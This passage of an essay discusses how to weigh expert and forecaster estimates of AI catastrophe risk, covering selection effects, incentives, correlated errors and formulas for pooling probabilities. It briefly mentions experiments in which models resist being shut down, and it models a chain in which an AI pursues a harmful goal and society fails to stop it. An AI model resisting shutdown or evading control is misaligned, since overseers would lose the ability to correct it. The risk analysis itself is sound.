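The 60% is a rough figure. A bet from 1970 to 1980 shares nine of its ten years with one from 1971 to 1981, so a century of data contains only about ten separate decades. But it's enough to show that the result of one bet was weak evidence. A reader who thought Simon would win such a bet 60% of the time if his theory was right, and 30% of the time if Ehrlich's was, should treat Simon's win as only two-to-one evidence in his favour.

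The bet also didn't measure hunger, which mattered most. Metal prices can rise because of a war or a building boom without anyone going hungry. The better evidence against Ehrlich is that famines were far smaller than he predicted, while food production per person rose. Like Hinton on radiologists, he knew his own subject but misjudged how people would respond to a change.

The two sides never agreed on a better test. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider challenged Simon to bet on 15 trends, including global temperature, carbon dioxide in the air and farmland per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on how well people lived rather than on the physical conditions around them. Each side wanted a measure it expected to favour its own view. People who make public bets about AI have the same difficulty, because a bet on a benchmark score is easy to settle but the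 winner may still be wrong about catastrophe.

### The five disputes compared

| Critic and target | What the critic got right | Did the disputed conclusion survive? | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher, on smoking | A link isn't proof of a cause; genes influence smoking | Yes | Cornfield's calculation and several new kinds of study |
| McIntyre and McKitrick, on past temperatures | The method was biased; the stated uncertainty was too small | Yes, with less certainty about early centuries | Reconstructions using other data and methods |
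| Armstrong and Green, on climate and polar bears | The bear forecasts rested on little data and few experts | Yes for warming; too early to say for the bears | Measured temperatures; for the listing, the courts |
| Royal Statistical Society, on Meadow's evidence | The deaths weren't shown to be independent; the figure wasn't the chance of innocence | No | Medical tests that the defence hadn't seen |
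| Simon, on scarce resources | Materials can get cheaper while population grows | No | Metal prices for the bet; the absence of mass famine for the larger claim |

The critic was right about something in all five disputes, but the specialists' conclusion survived in three of them. In those three, the specialists had evidence that the criticism didn't affect. Meadow had no comparable evidence for his calculation, and once statisticians had discredited it, the jury's other evidence was medical opinion on which doctors disagreed.

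Five cases are too few to support a rule that specialists win 60% of the time. Even if the cases had been picked at random, three out of five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They weren't picked at random. People remember them because a great statistician was wrong, an innocent woman went to prison or a famous biologist had to post a cheque. It is probably far more common for a statistician to find a mistake in a colleague's draft and for the colleague to correct it, which leaves no dispute to remember. Famous cases may therefore make outside criticism look less useful than it is.

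The table also depends on how each dispute is described. In the hockey stick dispute, the critics won if the question is whether Mann's group had shown that 1998 was the warmest year in a millennium, but lost if it is whether the late 20th century was unusually warm. Someone who knows the outcome can more easily pick a question that fits it and see faults in the losing side's arguments that weren't obvious at the time.

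AI catastrophe differs from the three cases in which the specialists' conclusion survived. Doctors could count deaths from lung cancer, and climate scientists could check tree rings against ice cores, glaciers and eventually thermometers. AI safety researchers can run experiments on some of the steps towards a catastrophe, but for the later steps they have no second source of data that could support their conclusion if a critic shows that an argument is unsound.

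## Allowing for incentives, selection and shared errors

When nobody can check a conclusion against a second source of data, people tend to judge it by who believes it and how many do. Both can mislead, since people join a group partly because of what they already think, they may benefit from a particular answer, and many of them may have got their view from the same book.

### How people become safety researchers or superforecasters

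People who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to take jobs making it safe. Suppose 1,000 students read the arguments about extinction, and 900 conclude that the risk is 1% while 100 put it at 20%. If half of the worried students and one in a hundred of the others go into AI safety, the field gains 50 researchers who put the risk at 20% and nine who put it at 1%. A survey of these researchers would find a large majority for 20%, even though most of the students who read the arguments chose 1%.

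A commenter under *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* likened surveys of researchers at AI companies to surveys of philosophers. Most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, but that doesn't mean most philosophers do.

The pattern would look the same if the 100 worried students were the ones who had understood the arguments. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* found that the more AI researchers had thought about very advanced AI, the more they believed in existential risks from it. As with Field's survey, though, worried people may have had more reason to think about the subject. To find out, someone would have to ask students for their estimates before they chose a career and again some years later. Until then, selection is a reason to give safety researchers' agreement less weight, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

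Superforecasters were selected too. They earned the title on questions that mostly resolved within months, and most things don't change in that time. Suppose Fay gives every proposed change a 10% chance and Gus gives every one 25%. If 15% of the changes happen, Fay gets the better (lower) Brier score, 0.130 to Gus's 0.138. If half of them happen, Gus does better, with 0.31 to Fay's 0.41. A tournament held in years with few changes would therefore pick Fay. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, where feedback on accuracy is slow. Some generalists who became very worried about AI may also have left forecasting to work on it, so those who remain would be less worried on average.

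Even among forecasters, recruitment can make a large difference to the forecasts. In summer 2022, Metaculus users put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause at 30%, while the tournament's superforecasters put it at 9% on a very similar question. Astral Codex Ten suggests this may be because Metaculus is especially popular with people who worry about such risks.

### Who took part in the studies

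About 500 people applied to join the 2022 tournament as experts. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that those who took part were in many ways a "convenience sample" of people willing to spend four months on it. He thought the most worried experts might have stayed away because they were busy trying to reduce the risks. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger. If many people stayed away for these reasons, the tournament got unusually calm experts and unusually worried superforecasters, and the true gap between the groups is wider than the one it measured.

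Another selection effect may have widened the measured gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Members of that movement came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks.

Email surveys have the same weakness, because most people don't reply. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers in summer 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% of respondents named existential risk. (The tournament's 3% forecast of extinction is unrelated.) If people with that worry were half as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be about 6%, which is still small. The question's wording is a bigger problem, since someone who puts the chance of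 extinction at 5% may still worry most about misinformation.

The same researchers criticise a 2023 survey that asked for the probability of extinction, noting that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it. The criticism is fair, but they present their own 3% as a corrective to the AI safety field's interest in long-term dangers. Both teams chose questions that suited their views of what matters.

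### What each side stands to gain or lose

| Group | Reasons to put the risk high | Reasons to put it low |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Grants and jobs depend on the danger seeming serious | Academics and officials may find a high estimate odd |
| AI company staff | Talk of danger makes the product sound powerful | Strict laws could reduce the value of their shares |
| Superforecasters | Nobody pays for forecasts of a risk that seems negligible | They have a reputation for calm judgement to protect |
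| Economists and other outside critics | Warnings attract attention | Their methods work best if AI is an ordinary technology |

Anyone who wants to dismiss an estimate of AI risk can find a motive that would explain it, so a merely possible motive is weak evidence of bias. A documented interest is stronger evidence, especially if it is large.

People at AI companies have the largest financial incentives. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Anthropic has 5,300 employees, many of whom will become millionaires as they sell their shares. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. At the November 2026 IPO price, that 80% would be worth $112 billion, and the 20% they keep would be worth about $28 billion.

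Those shares would probably fall if governments stopped companies from building more advanced AI. When Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, his statement could hurt his employer. This makes it more likely that he means it, though sincere people can be wrong. But Anthropic also benefits from its reputation for taking danger seriously. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what the staff believe.

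Anthropic's critics have interests too. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. He has since co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies.

Coefficient Giving funds AI safety research and, when it was called Open Philanthropy, paid for two forecasting studies, the 22-person adversarial collaboration and the superforecasters' ratings of Carlsmith's premises. Dustin Moskovitz, who founded it with his wife, Cari Tuna, was an early investor in Anthropic, though AsiaOne reports that the couple moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. A reader who distrusts safety researchers because of this donor should be equally skeptical of those two studies. However, the superforecasters in both gave low estimates of the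 risk, whereas bias toward a donor worried about AI would have raised them.

Forecasting organisations also have commercial interests. Good Judgment's business is a reason to check its claims about human and AI forecasters, but it gives the company no obvious reason to want low estimates of extinction risk. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a survey in which superforecasters expected AI to beat them on that benchmark by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did, even though this prediction was awkward for people with their reputation.

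When the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute defended forecasting research in an online debate, he declared his job as a conflict of interest. He also said he had been disappointed by the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI progress. Admissions like this, which weaken the speaker's own case, deserve more weight than claims that support it.

### False alarms and missed warnings

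People who agree about a probability may still fear different mistakes. A false alarm about AI could waste money and delay useful technology, while a missed warning could cost lives. Someone who wants to keep the expected harm as low as possible should raise the alarm when the probability is above:

Cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed warning)

A safety researcher who considers a missed warning 99 times as bad as a false alarm should speak up if they think the risk is above 1%, while an economist who considers the two errors equally bad should wait until their estimate reaches 50%. Both could think the risk is 5% and still argue in public, so a reader should ask each of them for a probability estimate before concluding that they disagree about the danger.

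Forecasters might be tempted to understate the risk of extinction, because nobody can collect a prize or be congratulated for having predicted it. According to Astral Codex Ten, this probably doesn't explain the tournament's results. Most of the prize money was for other things, such as persuasive arguments and forecasts of smaller events. Forecasts of 0.4% and 3% would also receive nearly the same score, so participants had little to gain by understating the risk.

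### What a motive can tell a reader

A motive is a reason to give less weight to someone's word. If outsiders can't test an unreleased model and an AI company employee says it is safe, a reader has only his word, and his shares in the company are a good reason to discount it. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend such scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political stake in a technology.

A motive is no reason to reject an argument that people can check. If the employee publishes his tests and outsiders get the same results, his shares don't affect whether those results are right. They may still have influenced which tests he published, so a reader who has time to check only part of his work should start with what he chose to measure and what he left out.

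Ronald Fisher smoked a pipe and was a paid consultant to the tobacco industry when he disputed that smoking causes lung cancer. Those were good reasons not to take his word for it, but answering his argument required Cornfield's calculation. Anyone who ignored Fisher's twin data because of who paid him would have missed his correct claim that genes influence whether people smoke.

### Why 80 experts can be worth about three

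Counting how many people hold a view is risky because, as Goldman argued, a second opinion may add nothing to the first. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a group of sources with related errors carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

Suppose n people estimate the same quantity. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. If ρ is 0, one person's error tells you nothing about another's, and if it is 1, they all make the same mistake. The error in their average then has a variance of:

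σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

For m people who err independently, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would be as informative as the group:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For 80 people whose errors correlate at 0.3, this is 80 / (1 + 79 × 0.3), or about 3.2.

| People in the group | Worth, if ρ = 0.1 | Worth, if ρ = 0.3 | Worth, if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
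| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 80 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The effective number of independent opinions can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between people's errors, however many people join. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 80 people to 1,000 adds less than a tenth of an independent opinion. One equally able person whose errors were unrelated to the group's would add a full independent opinion, provided the reader didn't just average her in as the 81st member.

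Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* explains that experts tend to agree because they have similar training, use the same data and hear each other's views. It cites correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Agreement is harmless when both experts are right, so the formula uses the correlation between their errors, ρ. Nobody has measured ρ for forecasts of AI catastrophe, so the 0.3 is only an illustration.

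Experts on AI risk share sources. Karger recalls arguments in the tournament in which an expert would cite *The Precipice*, where the philosopher Toby Ord gives his personal estimates of various risks, and a superforecaster would reply that this was just one philosopher's opinion. If twenty people repeat Ord's figure, the reader still has only one estimate.

*Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studied how to combine the views of experts who share information. Ignoring the overlap can cause large errors. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 10% likely, and five experts believe it because of a single report that she would treat as three-to-one evidence. Counting the report once raises her estimate to 25%, but counting it once for each expert raises it to 96%.

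### How to tell whether two groups err independently

Outsiders are valuable partly because they may make different mistakes. Suppose there are two groups of 80 people, each with a correlation of 0.3 between its members' errors. If the two groups' errors are unrelated, their combined judgment is worth that of about 6.5 independent people. If errors also correlate at 0.2 between the groups, it is worth that of only 3.9, not much more than one group alone.

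The best test for shared errors is to take resolved questions that both groups answered and note whether each group's estimate was too high or too low. Suppose each group is too high about half the time. If they err independently, they will be wrong in the same direction on about half the questions. If they are wrong in the same direction on eight questions out of ten, the correlation between the directions of their errors is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

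So far, specialists' and generalists' errors don't look independent. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups erred in the same direction on AI and on climate technology in the 2022 tournament. Later, biologists and superforecasters made the same mistake about when AI would reach certain abilities, and economists and machine-learning researchers made the same mistake about how much time it would save programmers. These are only a few cases, and the same burst of AI progress caused several of the errors.

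Groups can disagree and still share an error. The tournament's two groups disagreed widely about the risk of extinction but made the same mistake about AI spending. Karger warned Rodriguez and Harris against assuming that the true risk lies between the two groups' figures.

There are no errors to compare for catastrophe itself, so a reader has to look for indirect signs, such as whether people gave their estimates before hearing anyone else's. In the tournament's private first round, the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters at 0.5%. By the end the figures were 3% and 0.38%. Karger thinks news during the tournament may explain some of the drop. Still, the first-round figures are the better guide to what each group thought independently, because by the end the participants had spent months reading each other's arguments.

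Comparing their reasons also helps. If a safety researcher relies on experiments in which models resist being shut down, and a forecaster relies on how governments have handled past dangers, similar estimates from the two are substantial evidence. If both rely on METR's time horizons, a fault in METR's tasks would distort both estimates.

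## Turning the assessment into weights

A reader who has decided how far to trust each side may still need a single probability, perhaps to compare the cost of a safety rule with its benefit. Pooling combines several people's probabilities into one by a stated formula, and the choice of formula can noticeably change the result. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of extinction was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. With equal weight on the two groups, one common formula pools these medians to 1.7% and another pools them to 1.1%.

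### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

The weighted average multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. The weights must sum to 1:

Pooled probability = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂

With equal weights, 3% and 0.38% give 1.69%.

The second formula averages log-odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so 3% is odds of about 1 to 32 and 0.38% is about 1 to 262. The formula averages the logarithms of the odds:

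ln(pooled odds) = w × ln(odds₁) + (1 − w) × ln(odds₂)

With equal weights this gives odds of about 1 to 92, or 1.1%.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) argue in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the right formula depends on why the two people gave different numbers. The ordinary average is correct when one of several alternatives holds and nobody knows which. In their example, a question about "Cambridge" could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one and 80% of the other, and both readings are equally likely, the answer is 55%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* applies the same idea to a person who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another, and has no idea which to trust. It favours the ordinary average, which gives 5.5%, over averaging the log-odds, which would give 3.2%.

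Averaging log-odds is correct in some other cases, such as when both people have exaggerated what their evidence shows by a certain amount. Neither kind of average is right when two people have separate evidence. Suppose two doctors both start at 50%, run unrelated tests and each arrive at 80%. Each test multiplied the odds by four, so together they give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If both doctors had looked at the same scan, the answer would still be 80%, because multiplying the odds would count the scan twice.

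When the starting probability isn't 50%, the rule for separate evidence is:

Pooled odds = odds₁ × odds₂ / starting odds

This rule is of little use for estimating the risk of extinction. If both groups in the tournament had started with an estimate of 1%, the rule would give 1.2%. If they had started at 10%, it would give 0.1%, which is lower than either group's final estimate, because both would have found evidence against extinction. Nobody knows where they started, and they had spent months reading the same arguments.

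The log-odds average is also very sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities. If the superforecasters had said 0.0038% instead of 0.38%, the ordinary average would fall only from 1.7% to 1.5%, but the log-odds average would fall from 1.1% to 0.1%. A single answer of exactly zero makes the log-odds average zero, whatever everyone else thinks. Since few people can reliably tell a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 100,000 risk, the ordinary average is the safer default for catastrophe. However, it almost ignores how confident the sceptics are.

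Some forecasting teams also push the pooled probability away from 50%, which improved scores in studies that Tammet and colleagues cite. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 would turn 1.1% into 0.1% without any new evidence, and nobody could check for decades whether that had helped.

### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke, a mathematician formerly at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to set the weights by testing people. Analysts have used it in studies of nuclear safety, food poisoning and melting ice sheets, and during a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

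Experts answer the questions the analyst cares about, along with test questions from the same field whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

The analyst then gives each expert two scores on the test questions. One measures how well the expert's ranges match the true answers, and the other is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but anyone whose ranges match the answers too poorly gets no weight. The pooled forecast is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

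The latest evidence is *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), which covers 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. Cooke and his colleagues repeatedly set the weights using about 80% of a study's test questions and scored the pooled forecast on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would happen about twice in ten million tries. The weighted forecasts matched the true answers slightly less well, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54, but their narrower ranges more than made up for this.

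The gain is smaller for someone who only wants a best guess. Averaging the experts' middle estimates gave errors 1.65 times as large as Cooke's method did, and 1.46 times as large as pooling their full distributions with equal weights. Cooke's weights therefore cut the typical error by only about 12% compared with equal weights. Most of the improvement came from asking people for ranges and pooling those. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Their middle estimates averaged 533, but the pooled distributions had middle values close to the true number, 200.

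Cooke is testing his own method here, and other researchers who tested it have had mixed results. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes an early check by Robert Clemen in which Cooke's weights performed better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

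Cooke objects that these checks were unfair to his method because they left out one test question at a time. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. But if the analyst leaves out one tail to test the pooled forecast on it, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The objection is fair, but the example also shows how much one answer can change the weights. Colson and Cooke themselves found that weights based on only a few questions were unstable.

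Most questions about AI risk have yes-or-no answers, and the evidence for performance weights is weaker on such questions. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues applied Cooke's weights to yes-or-no questions about world events from the IARPA tournament. The weights slightly improved the forecasts of their best group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, even though they set and tested the weights on the same questions, which should have favored the weights.

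A reader without Cooke's test questions has to rely on other signs of skill. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) sorts these into five kinds, roughly from strongest to weakest. Past accuracy comes first, and subject expertise, which includes education, publications and knowledge tests, comes last.

### How far the 2022 results should shift the weights

The four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament are the closest thing to a set of test questions for AI. The experts gave them probabilities 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did.

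If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply these ratios to get about 65 to 1, which would raise the experts' weight from 50% to 98.5%. If we instead count the outcomes as a single surprise and use the groups' average probabilities of 24.6% and 9.7%, the ratio is about 2.5 to 1 in the experts' favour, and their weight rises to 72%.

| Weight on the experts | Extinction by 2100, weighted average | Extinction by 2100, log-odds |
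|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal weights) | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 72% (2.5 to 1) | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| 98.5% (65 to 1) | 3.0% | 2.9% |

The ratio of 2.5 to 1 is closer to the truth, because the same improvement in language models led to all four results. Once the first result had shown that progress was fast, the others added only a little evidence about which group had judged better. They added some because a system could have done well on multiple-choice questions and still failed at the mathematical olympiad. Counting the olympiad as a completely separate surprise would give about nine to one, which is probably too high.

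Weighting people by the probability they gave to what happened also has a poor record. Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang tested this in five studies in *On the Performance of Social Network and Likelihood Based Expert Weighting Schemes*, multiplying the probabilities across questions as in the 65 to 1 figure. The resulting weights did worse overall than Cooke's. In a study where options traders forecast a share index, their pooled ranges fitted the true values very well with equal weights (a score of 0.98 out of 1) but badly with the probability-based weights (0.04).

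The scheme also rewards overconfidence. If a forecaster believes an event is 60% likely and says so, she should expect the probability she gives to the actual outcome to average (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.4), or 52%. If she says 100% instead, she should expect it to average 60%, so she can expect more weight by claiming to be certain. There is no sign that the tournament's experts did this, but the incentive is another reason not to read much into a large ratio from a few questions.

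Even a ratio of 2.5 to 1 may not apply to forecasts of extinction. All four outcomes were about what AI systems could do, and someone can be right about that but wrong about whether governments would respond in time. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant link between accuracy in the tournament and estimates of long-run risk. The ratio is out of date even for AI progress, because superforecasters' forecasts are now about as bold as the experts'.

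### Pooling link by link

A reader can use different weights for different links in the chain to catastrophe instead of one overall weight. In the table below, a specialist and an outsider each estimate the probability of three links, assuming for each that the earlier links have happened. All the numbers are invented.

| Link | Specialist | Outsider | Weight on specialist | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
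| Someone builds a capable enough system | 80% | 50% | 0.7 | 71% |
| It pursues a harmful goal | 30% | 5% | 0.5 | 17.5% |
| Society fails to stop it | 40% | 10% | 0.4 | 22% |
| **All three** | **9.6%** | **0.25%** | | **2.7%** |

The specialist gets a weight of 0.7 on the first link, close to the 72% from the tournament. The second link gets equal weights because neither side has a record on it. The outsider, a good forecaster of politics in this example, gets slightly more weight on the third. Multiplying the pooled estimates for the three links gives 0.71 × 0.175 × 0.22, or 2.7%. Averaging the two final answers would give 4.9%.

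The difference comes mostly from pooling link by link, not from the more careful weights. Equal weights on every link would give 2.8%. Pooling link by link gives a lower answer because it allows for mixed cases, such as the specialist being right about the technology and the outsider about everything else. Averaging the final answers assumes that one of them is right about all three links.

The method therefore loses something when the links are correlated. Perhaps the specialist thinks AI will be hard to control, and this explains her high estimates for both the second link and the third. If she is right about one, she is then more likely to be right about the other. The weights in the table fit a case in which the specialist has a 40% chance of being right about all three links, a 10% chance of being right about only the first two, a 20% chance of being right about only the first and a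 30% chance of being right about none:

(0.4 × 9.6%) + (0.1 × 2.4%) + (0.2 × 0.4%) + (0.3 × 0.25%) = 4.2%

The weight on each link hasn't changed, but the risk has risen from 2.7% to 4.2%. If each person's estimates for different links rest on the same belief, 2.7% is too low. A reader who can't tell whether they do could report the range from 2.7% to 4.2%, which is narrow compared with the gap between 0.25% and 9.6%.

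### When not to pool

Pooling makes sense only if both numbers deserve some weight. When one side has made a demonstrable error, the reader should correct it first. Suppose a juror in the Sally Clark case had taken Meadow's 1 in 73 million as the chance that the deaths were natural, and had pooled it with Ray Hill's later estimate of 90%. The average would have been 45%, and the log-odds average about 1 in 2,800. Both averages would have given weight to a worthless number. A side that has corrected its mistake can still contribute, as AI 2027 could once its code was fixed.

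The two sides must also have answered the same question. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of catastrophe was 12% among experts and 2% among superforecasters, which average to 7%. Averaging the experts' 12% for catastrophe with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction gives 6.2%, which isn't an estimate of either.

Pooling is also unnecessary when every plausible number leads to the same decision. A rule that reduces the risk is worth its cost if the risk is above this threshold:

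Threshold = cost of the rule / (share of the risk it removes × value of avoiding the disaster)

Suppose three possible rules would each remove a twentieth of the risk of extinction from AI, and a government values avoiding extinction at $200 trillion. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Cost of the rule | Threshold | Worth it at 0.38%? | Worth it at 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.05% | Yes | Yes |
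| $150 billion | 1.5% | No | Yes |
| $500 billion | 5% | No | No |

The government can adopt the cheapest rule and reject the most expensive one whether it believes the experts or the superforecasters. Only the decision on the middle rule depends on whom it believes, and that decision also depends on the formula used to average their forecasts. With equal weights, the ordinary average of 1.7% is above the threshold and the log-odds average of 1.1% is below it. Tammet and colleagues prove that these two formulas always give results on the same side of 50% when they pool two people's probabilities with equal weights, but that doesn't help here because the thresholds for preventing a catastrophe are usually far below 50%.

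The government should also check the other numbers in the formula. If the middle rule removed only a fortieth of the risk, its threshold would be 3%, and even the experts' estimate would barely justify the rule. Finding out how well the rule works could then be more useful than arguing further about the weights.
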